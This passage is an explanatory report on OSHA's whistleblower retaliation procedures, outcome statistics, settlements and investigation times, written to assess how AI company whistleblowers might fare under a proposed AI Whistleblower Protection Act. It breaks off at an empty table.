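# The administrative record of OSHA's whistleblower protection program and what it predicts for AI whistleblowers

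## How a retaliation complaint moves through the Labor Department

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the US Labor Department agency that inspects workplaces and enforces safety rules. It also investigates complaints from workers who say an employer fired, demoted or otherwise punished them for reporting a hazard or a breach of the law. Congress gave it this role in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, and OSHA now handles such complaints under 24 other statutes, on subjects including trucking, nuclear power, food and securities fraud.

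In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would send AI company employees' retaliation complaints to the Secretary of Labor first. An engineer who lost a job after raising a safety concern would then file with a department whose investigators mostly hear from people who reported injuries and unsafe worksites.

The best evidence for how AI whistleblowers would fare is OSHA's record under the existing statutes. That record has been audited repeatedly by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and by the Office of Inspector General (OIG), the Labor Department's independent audit office. Their figures are easy to misread without knowing the procedure, because a dismissal can permanently end a case under one statute but let the worker request a full hearing under another.

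### Who judges the hazard

In a retaliation complaint, OSHA judges the punishment and mostly leaves the reported hazard to someone else. The *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022), OSHA's instructions to its investigators, gives the example of a roofer who is suspended after reporting missing fall protection. The retaliation complaint covers the suspension, and safety inspectors handle the fall protection report separately.

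Those inspectors also work for OSHA, which makes the roofer's case unusual. Under the other statutes, a different regulator enforces the underlying rules. OSHA's *Partner Agencies* list gives the Federal Aviation Administration for airline safety, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy for reactors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for corporate fraud. OSHA sends the relevant regulator a copy of each complaint and its outcome.

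Under most of the statutes, the worker only needs to have held a reasonable, good-faith belief that something was wrong, so an investigator does not have to establish that a plane was unsafe or that a company cheated its shareholders. (An exception is that truck drivers who refuse a trip because they believe it would break a safety regulation have to be right.) OSHA therefore does not need deep expertise in every industry it covers, though somebody still has to judge whether a belief about a reactor valve or an accounting entry was reasonable.

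### From filing to finding

OSHA accepts complaints orally, including by phone, or in writing, in any language, and its staff work out which statute applies. Workers have 30 days to file under section 11(c), the anti-retaliation clause of the 1970 act, and under six environmental laws. They have 90 days under the aviation law and 180 under most of the others. The filing period starts the day after the employer has both decided to act against the worker and told the worker about it. OSHA will extend the deadline if, for example, the employer hid the action, the worker was seriously ill, or the worker filed on time with an agency that had no power to help. It will not extend the deadline because workers did not know about it or were pursuing a union grievance or a private lawsuit.

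Next comes screening. Staff look for an allegation on each of four elements:

- the worker did something that the statute protects, such as reporting a violation;
- the employer knew or suspected it;
- the employer then took some action that would discourage a reasonable employee from speaking up;
- the protected act caused that action, at least in part.

Until March 2026, OSHA staff had to contact everyone who filed a complaint. A federal directive of March 9 ended that requirement. Alaska's state safety agency adopted the change in *Whistleblower Complaint Intake Closure Procedures* (2026), which attaches the federal text. Staff may now close a complaint without an interview if it is clear from the complaint itself that no OSHA statute covers it, that it was filed late with no sign of an excuse, or that it describes a hazard but no retaliation. The worker gets a letter and has 15 calendar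 days to reply. A worker who doesn't reply in time loses any chance of review and has to file again, which may well be too late if the statute allows only 30 days to file.

Everyone else gets a screening interview. If the complaint still lacks a required element afterwards, the investigator asks whether the worker will let OSHA close it. A worker who agrees gives up any appeal, but OSHA never tells the employer about the complaint. If the worker refuses, OSHA formally dismisses the complaint, which the worker can appeal, and sends the employer a copy. A person who still works there might therefore agree to the closure to keep the employer from finding out.

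If a complaint passes, OSHA dockets it, opens an investigation and writes to both sides. Many section 11(c) complaints go instead to the agencies of states that run their own approved safety programs. The employer has 20 days to send a written statement of its position, which the worker can then rebut in an interview or in writing. Investigators are not supposed to rely on anything in the employer's statement unless evidence supports it or the worker does not dispute it.

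The investigator then questions witnesses and collects documents. Company lawyers may generally sit in on interviews with managers, but not on interviews with ordinary employees. Much of the work is what OSHA calls pretext testing, which means checking whether the employer's stated reason for acting against the worker is the real one. If the company cites poor performance, the investigator checks whether the worker did perform poorly and how the company treated others who performed as badly. The investigator also looks at whether the company's explanation changed over time and whether managers started treating the worker differently after the report.

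OSHA's power to obtain evidence varies by statute. It can subpoena witnesses and records under section 11(c), the asbestos-in-schools law and the Affordable Care Act. Under the remaining statutes, it can do little more than warn an uncooperative employer that OSHA may assume any withheld evidence would hurt the employer's case. This looks like a weakness in cases where most of the evidence is in the employer's email.

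OSHA tells its investigators to act as neutral parties, not as the worker's representatives, and to stop gathering evidence when more is unlikely to change the outcome. They decide whether there is "reasonable cause" to believe that retaliation occurred. That standard is somewhat lower than the more-likely-than-not standard at a hearing, and an investigator can find reasonable cause without settling every conflict between witnesses. OSHA then makes a merit finding or dismisses the complaint, and a supervisor must approve either result. Before a dismissal, the investigator holds a closing conference with the worker to explain the recommendation and hear any new evidence. OSHA's *Policy Documents* list still includes the 2022 manual, along with a pilot program on closing conferences that began in August 2026.

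The parties can settle at any point. OSHA encourages its investigators to help them settle, and its policy is to seek a settlement before litigation in every case it thinks has merit. It also has to approve private settlements between the worker and the employer. Under section 11(c), OSHA can settle with the employer without the worker's consent.

OSHA has 90 days to investigate a complaint under section 11(c), 60 days under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud, and 30 days under the environmental laws, according to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009). The aviation law also allows 60 days. If OSHA misses a deadline, the investigation simply continues. Under statutes that provide for a hearing, a worker can ask OSHA to stop investigating and issue a finding based on the evidence it has, which the agency calls expedited case processing. OSHA may agree if the evidence so far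 doesn't show reasonable cause, or if it favors the worker so strongly that further investigation wouldn't matter. Some workers who ask are presumably hoping for a fast dismissal, because a dismissal lets them go before a judge.

### Section 11(c): the department decides whether to sue

About 70% of the retaliation complaints that OSHA receives fall under Section 11(c), according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an analysis by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers. Section 11(c) is also the harder of the two main legal tracks for a worker.

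The test of causation is "but-for", which means there is no violation if the employer would have punished the worker even without the report. The report need not be the only reason for the punishment, or even the main one.

An investigator who thinks a section 11(c) complaint has merit cannot order the employer to do anything. The case goes to the Labor Department's legal office, the Office of the Solicitor. If the lawyers there want to bring the case and the Justice Department gives permission, the Labor Department sues the employer in federal district court. If either office declines, OSHA dismisses the complaint, even though the investigator thought it had merit.

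A worker whose section 11(c) complaint is dismissed cannot take the case to court alone and has no right to a hearing, but can request a review by writing to OSHA's national whistleblower office within 15 calendar days of receiving the dismissal. Staff there read the case file and check whether the decision fits the evidence and the law. They can uphold the dismissal, send the case back to the region for more investigation, or conclude that it has merit and return it for referral to the Solicitor. If the Justice Department then decides against a lawsuit, the worker generally cannot ask for another review. The worker may therefore go through the whole process without appearing before anyone outside the executive branch.

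### The AIR21 procedure: a finding, then a fresh hearing

Congress wrote a different process into a 2000 aviation law, the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21), and has since copied it into many other statutes. The AI bill also uses it. OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025), a rule for one of the statutes that use this process, sets out the steps from complaint to court of appeals.

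The burdens of proof favor the worker to a degree rare in employment law. The worker has to show that the protected report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, which means any factor that, alone or with others, affected the decision in some way. The employer can then avoid liability only by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. OSHA tells its investigators that clear and convincing evidence is evidence showing that something is highly probable or reasonably certain.

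Suppose a manager fires an inspector who has missed several deadlines and has just written an irritating memo about safety. Under section 11(c), the inspector loses if the missed deadlines alone would have led to the firing. Under the AIR21 procedure, the inspector needs to show only that the memo played some part, and any doubt about whether the company would have fired them without it counts against the company. The environmental laws fall between the two. They require the memo to have been a "motivating", or substantial, factor, and the employer can defend itself by showing that it would more likely than not have fired the inspector anyway.

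When OSHA finds that a complaint has merit under this procedure, it issues a preliminary order. If the worker was fired or demoted, the order must generally require immediate reinstatement, but OSHA must first give the employer the substance of the evidence and 10 calendar days to respond. The order can also include back pay and compensation. By objecting, an employer can delay the payments but not the reinstatement. In April 2026, for example, the department ordered a New Mexico inspection company to reinstate and compensate a worker who had stopped the installation of a gas pipeline in Oklahoma over safety concerns, as reported in HSE Review's *Inspection company ordered to reinstate whistleblower* (2026).

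Either side then has 30 days (60 under the pipeline law) to object and request a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge. If nobody objects, the order becomes final and no court can review it. If either side objects, the judge considers the case afresh and gives no weight to OSHA's findings. GAO describes a process close to an ordinary trial, in which the parties exchange evidence, which can take six months or longer, attend a hearing that can last several weeks, and then submit written arguments.

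OSHA normally stops taking part at this stage. Workers who won a merit finding have to prove their case again, with or without a lawyer. In trucking and maritime cases, the department's lawyers ordinarily argue for OSHA's finding, though they may leave that to the worker's own lawyer if there is one. A merit finding therefore helps a worker less than it might seem to, unless it leads to a settlement or the employer accepts it. Because the case is heard again, a dismissal also hurts a worker less than it would under section 11(c).

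The losing side can petition the Administrative Review Board, which acts for the Secretary of Labor. The department has 120 days after the hearing ends to issue a final order, and either party then has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals.

### The kick-out, and which workers have it

Many of the statutes let a worker take the claim to federal district court if the Secretary of Labor has issued no final decision within a set period after filing, often 180 or 210 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith. Practitioners call this the kick-out. A decision is final only when the department's whole internal process has ended, so a worker whose complaint OSHA has already dismissed can still use the kick-out while the case is waiting for an administrative law judge.

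In OSHA's 2022 list of the statutes, every law with a contributing-factor test has a kick-out except the aviation law that supplied the procedure. The table lists the main safety statutes.

| Field | Who regulates the hazard | Days to file | Test of causation | Kick-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety (section 11(c)) | OSHA | 30 | But-for | No |
| Pollution (six environmental laws) | Environmental Protection Agency | 30 | Motivating factor | No |
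| Aviation (AIR21) | Federal Aviation Administration | 90 | Contributing factor | No |
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Department of Energy | 180 | Contributing factor | Yes |
| Rail | Federal Railroad Administration | 180 | Contributing factor | Yes |
| Trucking | Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 180 | Contributing factor | Yes |
| Pipelines | Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | 180 | Contributing factor | Yes |
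| Food | Food and Drug Administration | 180 | Contributing factor | Yes |

An airline mechanic whose complaint is being investigated slowly can ask for expedited processing and then take the case to the department's judges, but this route does not lead to a jury trial. A railroad worker can instead sue once the waiting period has passed.

In a recent trucking case reported in the Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*, a worker filed a complaint with OSHA on November 15, 2024, and OSHA found no reasonable cause on September 16, 2025. The worker objected, and the case went to an administrative law judge. On April 9, 2026, before any hearing, the worker told the judge that he was moving the case to federal court in Illinois. The Review Board then received a petition, which it rejected for lack of jurisdiction in July 2026, leaving OSHA's finding as the only ruling on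 the facts twenty months after the worker filed.

The office that handles the first stage may change. The White House budget for fiscal 2027, dated April 3, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *Proposed FY27 Budget Would Move VEVRAA and Section 503 Enforcement*, would move enforcement of most of the whistleblower statutes from OSHA to a new Office of Civil Rights elsewhere in the Labor Department. According to Conn Maciel Carey, 38 of OSHA's 114 whistleblower staff would move, and OSHA would keep section 11(c). Labor attorneys quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* read the other statutes as letting the Secretary choose the office, so the move may not need new legislation. The burdens of proof, hearings and kick-outs are in the statutes and would not change, but AI complaints might then go to an office with no track record.

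### What the outcome categories mean

OSHA records how each complaint ended under a short list of headings.

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| Merit | OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. Under section 11(c), the department's lawsuit serves as the finding. |
| Settled | Worker and employer signed a settlement agreement drawn up through OSHA. |
| Settled other | They settled by another route, such as a private agreement that OSHA then approved, or a deal in a parallel case. |
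| Dismissed | OSHA docketed the complaint and closed it without a merit finding or any of the other outcomes here. |
| Withdrawn | The worker dropped the complaint, with OSHA's approval, and gave up all right to review. |
| Kick-out | The worker took the claim to federal court while OSHA still had the case. |
| Administrative closure | Staff closed the complaint before docketing, either with the worker's consent after an interview or because the worker did not respond. |
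| Intake closure | Staff closed the complaint on the paperwork alone, without an interview (since March 2026). |

Complaints in the last two rows never become investigations, so a success rate for docketed complaints leaves them out. The kick-out row covers only complaints that workers take to federal court before OSHA issues its decision. The trucking worker who left for federal court in 2026 had already received that decision, so his complaint counts as a dismissal at the investigation stage.

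"Dismissed" covers the widest range of cases. Many of these complaints were fully investigated, but OSHA found too little evidence. Others were filed late, and the worker insisted on a formal decision. OSHA also dismisses complaints when workers stop responding. If a worker doesn't reply to a call and an email within 48 hours, OSHA sends a written warning, and after 10 more days without a reply it can close the case. It also dismisses complaints when it defers to an arbitration result or another agency's ruling, even if the worker won there. The category can also include workers who asked for expedited processing to reach a judge, and section 11(c) complainants whom the investigator believed but whose cases the government's lawyers would not take.

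## Outcome statistics: how many complaints succeed, settle or fail

OSHA very rarely rules for the worker, but about a quarter of docketed complaints end in a merit finding or a settlement. Of the 19,003 determinations in OSHA's tables for fiscal years 2018 to 2023 (October 2017 to September 2023), 203 (1.1%) were merit findings and 4,570 (24.0%) were settlements of either kind. OSHA dismissed 10,808 complaints (56.9%), and workers withdrew 3,097 (16.3%) and took 325 (1.7%) to federal court through the kick-out.

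OSHA does not seem to have published outcomes for any year after 2023, which was still the latest year on its statistics page in May 2026. OSHA's entry in the federal data catalog lists the dataset as updated every three months but still links to the 2023 tables. Because of the Privacy Act, OSHA releases only totals for each statute, so outsiders can't examine individual cases. For fiscal 2025, OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* gives 3,352 complaints docketed and 3,245 investigations completed, but no outcomes.

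### Why 1.1% is not the share of workers OSHA believed

Since OSHA tries to settle the cases it thinks have merit, the merit column includes only those that did not settle. But a settlement doesn't show that the investigator believed the worker. An employer may pay a few thousand dollars to avoid a larger legal bill, before anyone has tested the evidence. OSHA's tables put merit findings and both kinds of settlement under the heading "Positive Outcome for Complainant", which overstates some of them. If nobody had settled, OSHA would probably have upheld well over 1.1% but less than 25% of docketed complaints. The tables don't allow a narrower estimate.

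Merit findings have also become rarer. In 2023 OSHA made 23 in 3,649 determinations, or 0.6%, the lowest share in any year since 2005. The highest was 2.9% in 2009 (57 of 1,943), according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received*, which covers 2008 to 2018. OSHA closed more cases in 2023 than in any of those years. Dismissals rose by 510 from 2022 and settlements by 155, but merit findings did not rise. Settlements have made up between 22% and 26% of determinations every year since 2014.

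Over a longer period, workers have done slightly better. Merit findings and settlements made up 21% of determinations in 2005, according to figures in OSHA's *Cases Received*, and 25% in 2018 to 2023. All of the increase came from "settled other", the category for private agreements and similar deals, which rose from 4.6% of determinations to 11.9%. Settlements drawn up through OSHA fell from 14.1% to 12.2%. Some of this could reflect a change in how staff record private deals rather than in how many workers get one.

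OSHA counts determinations per worker, so a case brought by three people appears as three outcomes, which can distort small totals. Aviation merit findings rose from 2 in 2008 to 15 in 2009, then fell to 1 in 2010. OSHA recorded eight more aviation determinations than aviation cases in 2009, so at least part of the increase probably came from workers who filed together. In the 2023 table, the number of determinations equals the number of cases under every statute, which had not happened in the previous five years, so OSHA may have switched to counting cases.

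OSHA has also revised past figures. One edition of its tables lists 55 merit findings for 2011, and a later one lists 48. The earlier edition has no column for kick-outs (complaints that workers took to court). When OSHA added one, withdrawals for 2012 dropped from 565 to 523, so it had apparently been counting most kick-outs as withdrawals.

### Outcomes by statute

Section 11(c) accounts for 68% of all determinations, so the overall averages mostly reflect that one law. The table shows totals for the same six years by statute.

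| Field | Determinations | Merit | Settled | Settled other | Dismissed | Kick-out | Withdrawn | Merit or settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety (section 11(c)) | 12,957 | 105 | 1,865 | 1,578 | 6,966 | 0 | 2,443 | 27.4% |
| Trucking | 1,946 | 27 | 251 | 185 | 1,226 | 56 | 201 | 23.8% |
| Rail | 1,318 | 20 | 34 | 134 | 895 | 122 | 113 | 14.3% |
| Corporate fraud (Sarbanes-Oxley) | 803 | 9 | 32 | 124 | 466 | 89 | 83 | 20.5% |
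| Aviation (AIR21) | 484 | 13 | 28 | 53 | 330 | 0 | 60 | 19.4% |
| Food | 376 | 2 | 30 | 43 | 233 | 7 | 61 | 19.9% |
| Pollution (six environmental laws) | 278 | 11 | 28 | 31 | 173 | 0 | 35 | 25.2% |
| Nuclear power | 159 | 2 | 4 | 39 | 91 | 6 | 17 | 28.3% |
| Pipelines | 39 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 1 | 5 | 20.5% |
| All others | 643 | 10 | 41 | 66 | 403 | 44 | 79 | 18.2% |
| Total | 19,003 | 203 | 2,315 | 2,255 | 10,808 | 325 | 3,097 | 25.1% |

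Workers get favorable outcomes more often under section 11(c) than under the other statutes, even though section 11(c) is much harder on them. Merit findings are rarer, at 0.8% of section 11(c) determinations against 1.6% for all the other statutes together, but settlements are more common (26.6% against 18.6%).

Section 11(c) complaints may settle more often for two reasons. The claims tend to be small, which makes them cheaper to settle. Workers under most of the other statutes can also reject a poor offer and take the case to a judge, whereas someone with a section 11(c) complaint has to take what is available while OSHA has the case. If the second reason is right, a lower settlement rate at this stage could mean that workers are in a stronger position. The tables can't distinguish between the two explanations.

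Workers used kick-outs to take 11% of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and 9% of rail complaints to court before OSHA had ruled, but only 3% of trucking complaints. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, 89 workers left for court and 9 got a merit finding from OSHA. OSHA's tables don't show how those court cases ended. If workers with lawyers and strong evidence are the most likely to go to court, the success rate among those who stay would understate the strength of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints overall.

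Section 11(c) settlements were split fairly evenly between those drawn up through OSHA and those reached elsewhere. In nuclear cases, 39 of the 43 settlements were reached elsewhere, as were about four in five in both rail and Sarbanes-Oxley cases. This is most likely because these workers more often have lawyers, who negotiate with the company directly.

Some of these rows have too few merit findings to say much about. OSHA made 2 merit findings in nuclear cases in six years, and one more would have raised the rate from 1.3% to 1.9%. The pipeline statute has the highest merit rate in the table, at 10%, but this rests on 4 findings, 3 of them from 2018. Even in trucking, which had nearly 2,000 determinations, merit findings fell from 11 in 2020 to none in 2023.

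### How GAO checked the 2007 figures

All of this assumes that OSHA's staff entered the right outcome for each case. GAO checked this for cases closed in fiscal 2007. OSHA's database listed 1,864 such cases, and 390 (21%) favored the worker: 371 settlements and 19 other complaints that OSHA thought had merit.

GAO asked OSHA for the paperwork on every settlement. OSHA's procedures required a written agreement signed by both sides, but OSHA could not produce one for 58 complaints and sent summary reports, memos or decision letters instead. GAO's staff read these and concluded that 5 of the complaints recorded as settled had been dismissed and 18 had been withdrawn. They couldn't tell what had happened to another 25. The errors came from four regions, with the vast majority from one.

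Of the 19 complaints with merit, OSHA sent 12 to the department's lawyers for litigation. According to an OSHA official, none of the 12 went to court and all were dismissed. Only the other 7 led to a letter telling the employer what it had to do.

These corrections reduced the number of favorable outcomes from 390 to 355, or from 21% to 19%. GAO still counted the 25 unclear settlements as favorable. Without them, the share would be just under 18%.

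GAO requested every settlement file but checked only a sample of dismissals and withdrawals, which it found were accurately recorded. The sample could have missed a few successes wrongly entered as dismissals, but it would take a fairly large number of them to cancel out the errors GAO did find.

OSHA has since redesigned the database and added data entry rules to its 2011 manual, and GAO counts its recommendation on data accuracy as implemented. If the settlement columns for 2018 to 2023 still had errors at the 2007 rate, the share of favorable outcomes would be between 22% and 24% instead of 25%. That overstatement of one to three percentage points would matter less than the choice of which complaints to count.

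The definition of merit under section 11(c) is a larger problem when comparing years. The 2007 count included complaints that OSHA had only referred to the Labor Department's lawyers. OSHA's current manual counts a complaint as a merit finding only when the department sues. If staff follow the manual, the 105 section 11(c) merit findings from 2018 to 2023 all led to lawsuits, a much stronger outcome than a referral.

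### What happened after OSHA's decision

OSHA's tables only cover outcomes up to the end of the investigation, so they don't count workers who lose at that stage but win on appeal. GAO read the appeal decisions from fiscal 2007 to find out how many workers did.

No worker's request for review under section 11(c) succeeded in the 69 cases completed by OSHA's appeals committee, which then handled these requests. The committee upheld OSHA's decision in 66 cases and sent three back to the regions for more investigation. It later denied two of those three, and the worker in the third withdrew during the reinvestigation.

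Workers did much better before the administrative law judges. Of the 207 cases the judges closed that year, 71 (about a third) ended in a settlement or a ruling for the worker. Workers withdrew 34, and the judges dismissed 102. But 21 of those dismissals shouldn't count as defeats, because the workers had taken their cases to federal court after the department missed its deadline. Another 21 dismissals were for late appeals.

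The Administrative Review Board decided 50 cases. It dismissed or denied half of them, and 4 ended in a settlement for the worker. In another 4 it overturned a judge's decision that had favored the worker, and in one it reduced the worker's award.

Counting the hearings could raise the overall success rate substantially. According to GAO's corrected figures, OSHA closed 658 cases in 2007 under statutes that allow a hearing, and 126 of them (19%) favored the worker. Adding the 71 successes before judges would bring this to about 30%. This is only a rough estimate, because the judges were mostly deciding complaints that OSHA had investigated earlier, and a few of the 71 workers may already have won at OSHA. Still, it suggests that the tables understate the eventual success rate of workers with a right to a hearing, possibly by a third or more.

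### How the success rate changes with the denominator

Most complaints are never docketed, so they don't appear in OSHA's outcome tables. In fiscal 2025 OSHA received 14,125 complaints and docketed 3,352, or 24%. If outcomes in 2025 resembled those of 2018 to 2023, about 6% of people who filed got a merit finding or a settlement, including about one in 400 filers who got a merit finding.

| What the rate is a share of | Merit finding | Merit finding or settlement |
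|---|---|---|
| All complaints received (estimate) | 0.25% | 6% |
| All determinations on docketed complaints | 1.1% | 25% |
| The same, without withdrawals and kick-outs | 1.3% | 31% |
| Only merit findings and dismissals | 1.8% | n/a |

The 6% figure is too low for a worker who is covered by a statute and files on time. GAO reviewed complaints that staff had screened out in 2007 and found that most often the allegation lacked a required element. Many of the others were late or outside OSHA's jurisdiction. For a worker without those problems, the 25% figure for docketed complaints is probably closer to the odds, at least before any appeal.

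The 1.8% is the most misleading of the four figures for judging whether investigators side with employers. It counts only the cases OSHA ruled on, and employers are most likely to settle the complaints that worry them most, so many of the strongest cases are left out. Outside researchers have studied why the merit rate is low.

Changes in screening can also move these rates without changing the outcome of any worker's case. OSHA recently revised its online complaint form to redirect people whose complaints belong with another agency. It expects complaints to drop by 3% in fiscal 2026, to 13,701, while the number it dockets has stayed about the same. The share of complaints that succeed will then rise slightly.

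In 2007 the differences between regions were far larger than that. In the five regions that GAO visited, staff screened out about 590 complaints and investigated 861. One region screened out 222 and investigated 163, while another screened out 11 and investigated 190. Officials told GAO that the regions applied different standards. A region that dockets nearly every complaint will dismiss many hopeless ones, so it will look harsher in the statistics than a region that screens out the same complaints.

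OSHA did not record screened-out complaints in its central database until October 2010, so national success rates for all complaints cannot be calculated for the period before then. If the five regions matched the national success rate of 19% for investigated cases, their success rate for all complaints, including those screened out, would be about 11%.

Between February and May 2020, workers filed 1,618 retaliation complaints related to COVID-19. OSHA staff closed 858 of these (53%) at screening and docketed 404 (25%), according to inspector general figures in Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. The National Employment Law Project, a worker advocacy group, found in *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints* that OSHA had resolved 35 (2%) of the 1,744 complaints filed by August 9.

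That 2% mostly reflects how new the complaints were. None was more than about six months old, and many of the 348 that NELP counted as docketed must still have been under investigation. NELP's count of docketed complaints is also lower than the inspector general's, even though it ends more than two months later. NELP used OSHA's public data, which may classify complaints differently.

### What workers got from settlements

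Because settlements make up nearly all the favorable outcomes, the value of the process to workers depends mostly on their terms. OSHA's tables don't give terms or amounts, so the best information is again GAO's, from 288 settlement agreements signed in fiscal 2007. About 90% included some payment to the worker, such as back pay, damages, or "front pay", which is money for future wages and often takes the place of getting the job back.

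| Field | Agreements with a payment | Average | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety (section 11(c)) | 172 | $5,288 | $65 | $94,500 |
| Trucking | 38 | $6,617 | $176 | $81,500 |
| Aviation (AIR21) | 6 | $10,083 | $1,000 | $22,500 |
| Pollution (six environmental laws) | 5 | $41,821 | $2,000 | $99,920 |
| Nuclear power | 2 | $70,176 | $8,000 | $132,352 |
| Corporate fraud (Sarbanes-Oxley) | 35 | $133,575 | $5,000 | $775,000 |

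The average across all statutes was about $24,000, but almost no group of workers averaged close to that. The 35 Sarbanes-Oxley agreements account for roughly three-quarters of the money. Section 11(c) workers signed two-thirds of the agreements and averaged about $5,300. A few large payments inflate even that figure, and the largest makes up about a tenth of the section 11(c) total. GAO gives no medians, which would presumably be lower.

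Pay is the obvious reason for the gap. Back pay depends on salary, and people who report securities fraud tend to earn more than people who report an unguarded machine. Sarbanes-Oxley complainants also more often have lawyers, and the threat of a federal lawsuit probably raises their settlements. The aviation, environmental and nuclear averages come from only 13 agreements in total, so they could easily have been quite different in another year.

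More recent figures are scarce. In fiscal 2014, OSHA obtained over $35 million for workers and got 69 of them reinstated, counting both merit findings and settlements, according to *OIG Report Recommends Improvements to OSHA Whistleblower Program*, a post by Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers. OSHA recorded 810 favorable outcomes that year, so the average would be about $43,000. As in 2007, a few large awards probably account for much of the total. The post mentions an order for one railway to pay $536,000.

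If the reinstatement figure is complete, only about one in twelve workers with a favorable outcome got their job back. Some of the others had never lost it, because retaliation can also mean suspension or demotion, and some surely did not want to return to a manager who had fired them. Still, a typical successful complaint seems to have ended in a payment rather than reinstatement.

At $20 an hour, a $5,288 settlement equals between six and seven weeks of full-time pay. That might fully compensate a worker who found a similar job within two months, but it would be a poor deal for one who spent a year unemployed. Judging a settlement requires knowing the wages lost, the strength of the evidence, the lawyer's share, and any promises the worker made in return, such as staying quiet or never applying to the company again. Neither OSHA's tables nor GAO's averages include these facts.

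Earlier audits found settlement procedures that may have kept workers from getting full relief, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (2010). OSHA's count of positive outcomes doesn't adjust for this. It counts a $65 payment the same as a $775,000 one, and presumably includes section 11(c) settlements that OSHA reached with the employer over the worker's objection.

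## Time records: how long cases take

In early 2020 OSHA took an average of 279 days to close an investigation, about three times the longest deadline in its statutes. A case that goes on to a hearing and a final appeal within the Labor Department probably takes more than two and a half years. Both figures are uncertain because the published numbers measure different things and GAO found that many of OSHA's dates were wrong.

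### What the published figures measure

OSHA's completed investigations took an average of 279 days, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2020), an audit of how OSHA handled complaints during the pandemic.

OSHA's budget documents now report pending age instead, which is the average time that open cases have been open so far. The two numbers can differ widely. If complaints arrived at a steady rate and every investigation took exactly 300 days, the open cases on any given day would be 150 days old on average, because some would have just arrived and others would be nearly done. In practice, some cases stay open much longer than the rest, which raises pending age.

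Pending age and completion time can move in opposite directions. When investigators close their oldest cases, pending age drops at once, but the average completion time for that year rises because it includes those old cases. A surge of new complaints also lowers pending age without making any case finish sooner.

A worker whose employer contests the case through every appeal cares most about the total time from filing to the last appeal. Neither OSHA nor its auditors report that figure, so the only way to estimate it is to add the average times for the investigation, the hearing and the final review.

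Two other averages are easy to misread. The 634-day average in the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) measures how far late cases in one region ran past their deadlines, not how long they took. The pandemic audit reports that OSHA closed 252 of the investigations it opened between February and May 2020 in an average of 42 days. But the auditors stopped counting at the end of May, when another 881 were still open, so the average could include only the quickest cases.

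### Why GAO could not use OSHA's dates

GAO concluded that it could not determine from OSHA's database how long investigations took in fiscal 2007. Its staff compared randomly selected case files with the database at five regional offices and found many errors at four of them. In three regions, the opening date was wrong or undocumented for at least one-sixth of the files.

One region had no correct closing dates. Under OSHA's rules, a case closes on the day the agency sends its decision to the worker and the employer, but this region entered the earlier date on which a supervisor signed the investigator's report.

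Some cases had recorded opening dates up to 50 days too late or closing dates up to 27 days too early, which made them look faster than they were. Others had closing dates up to 121 days too late, which made them look slower. OSHA did not require anyone to check the dates, and some regions had not audited their whistleblower work in years.

GAO therefore used paper files from three regions instead. In each region, it picked at least three cases each under section 11(c), Sarbanes-Oxley and the environmental laws, choosing at random among cases that the database listed as short, medium or long. Of the 30 case files, 10 were too incomplete to show how long the investigation had lasted.

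| Field | Cases | Days allowed | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety (section 11(c)) | 6 | 90 | 41 | 182 |
| Corporate fraud (Sarbanes-Oxley) | 7 | 60 | 89 | 320 |
| Pollution (six environmental laws) | 7 | 30 | 40 | 323 |

None of the 14 Sarbanes-Oxley and environmental cases met its deadline. A sample of 20 cases can't support much beyond that. GAO deliberately included both fast and slow cases, so their average length would mean little, and it had to sort them by speed using the same database it had just found unreliable.

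For nine of the cases, GAO could also time each phase. Gathering and analyzing the evidence took from 8 to 233 days. The opening and closing phases, which are mostly screening and paperwork, could each take more than 40 days, longer than the 30 days the environmental laws allow for the entire investigation. That deadline is especially hard to meet because the employer has 20 days to respond to the complaint, which leaves 10 days for the rest of the investigation.

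### Investigation times since 2010

The table puts the later figures in order. The durations and pending ages should not be read as one series.

| Period | Days | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2010 | 150 | Completed investigations |
| October 2012 to March 2014 | 238 | Late investigations only |
| July 2014 | 307 | Age of open cases, leaving out complaints filed after March 2014 |
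| Fiscal 2016 | 277 | Time to a determination |
| Fiscal 2018 | 284 | Time to a determination |
| January to March 2020 | 279 | Completed investigations |
| Fiscal 2024 | 184 or 187 | Pending age |

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs* (2015) reports that, in its 2014 figures, 3,206 of the 4,475 investigations reviewed (72%) missed the statutory deadline.

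The 238 days that the audit reports for these investigations is the average for only the late ones, which had deadlines averaging about 75 days and overran them by an average of 163 days. It leaves out the 1,269 investigations that met the deadline and seems to include 1,116 cases that were still open when OSHA supplied the data. The audit compares the 238 days with the 150 days from 2010, and the 2020 audit compares its own 279 days with the 238.

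If the on-time cases were included, the average would be at most about 193 days, although it would have risen again as the open cases closed. Investigations probably did get slower after 2010, but by less than the increase from 150 to 238 days.

The deadlines themselves seem to have made almost no difference. The audit's breakdown by deadline lets one work out how long the late investigations took in total:

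| Days allowed | Investigations | Finished on time | Average overrun of late cases | Average total for late cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
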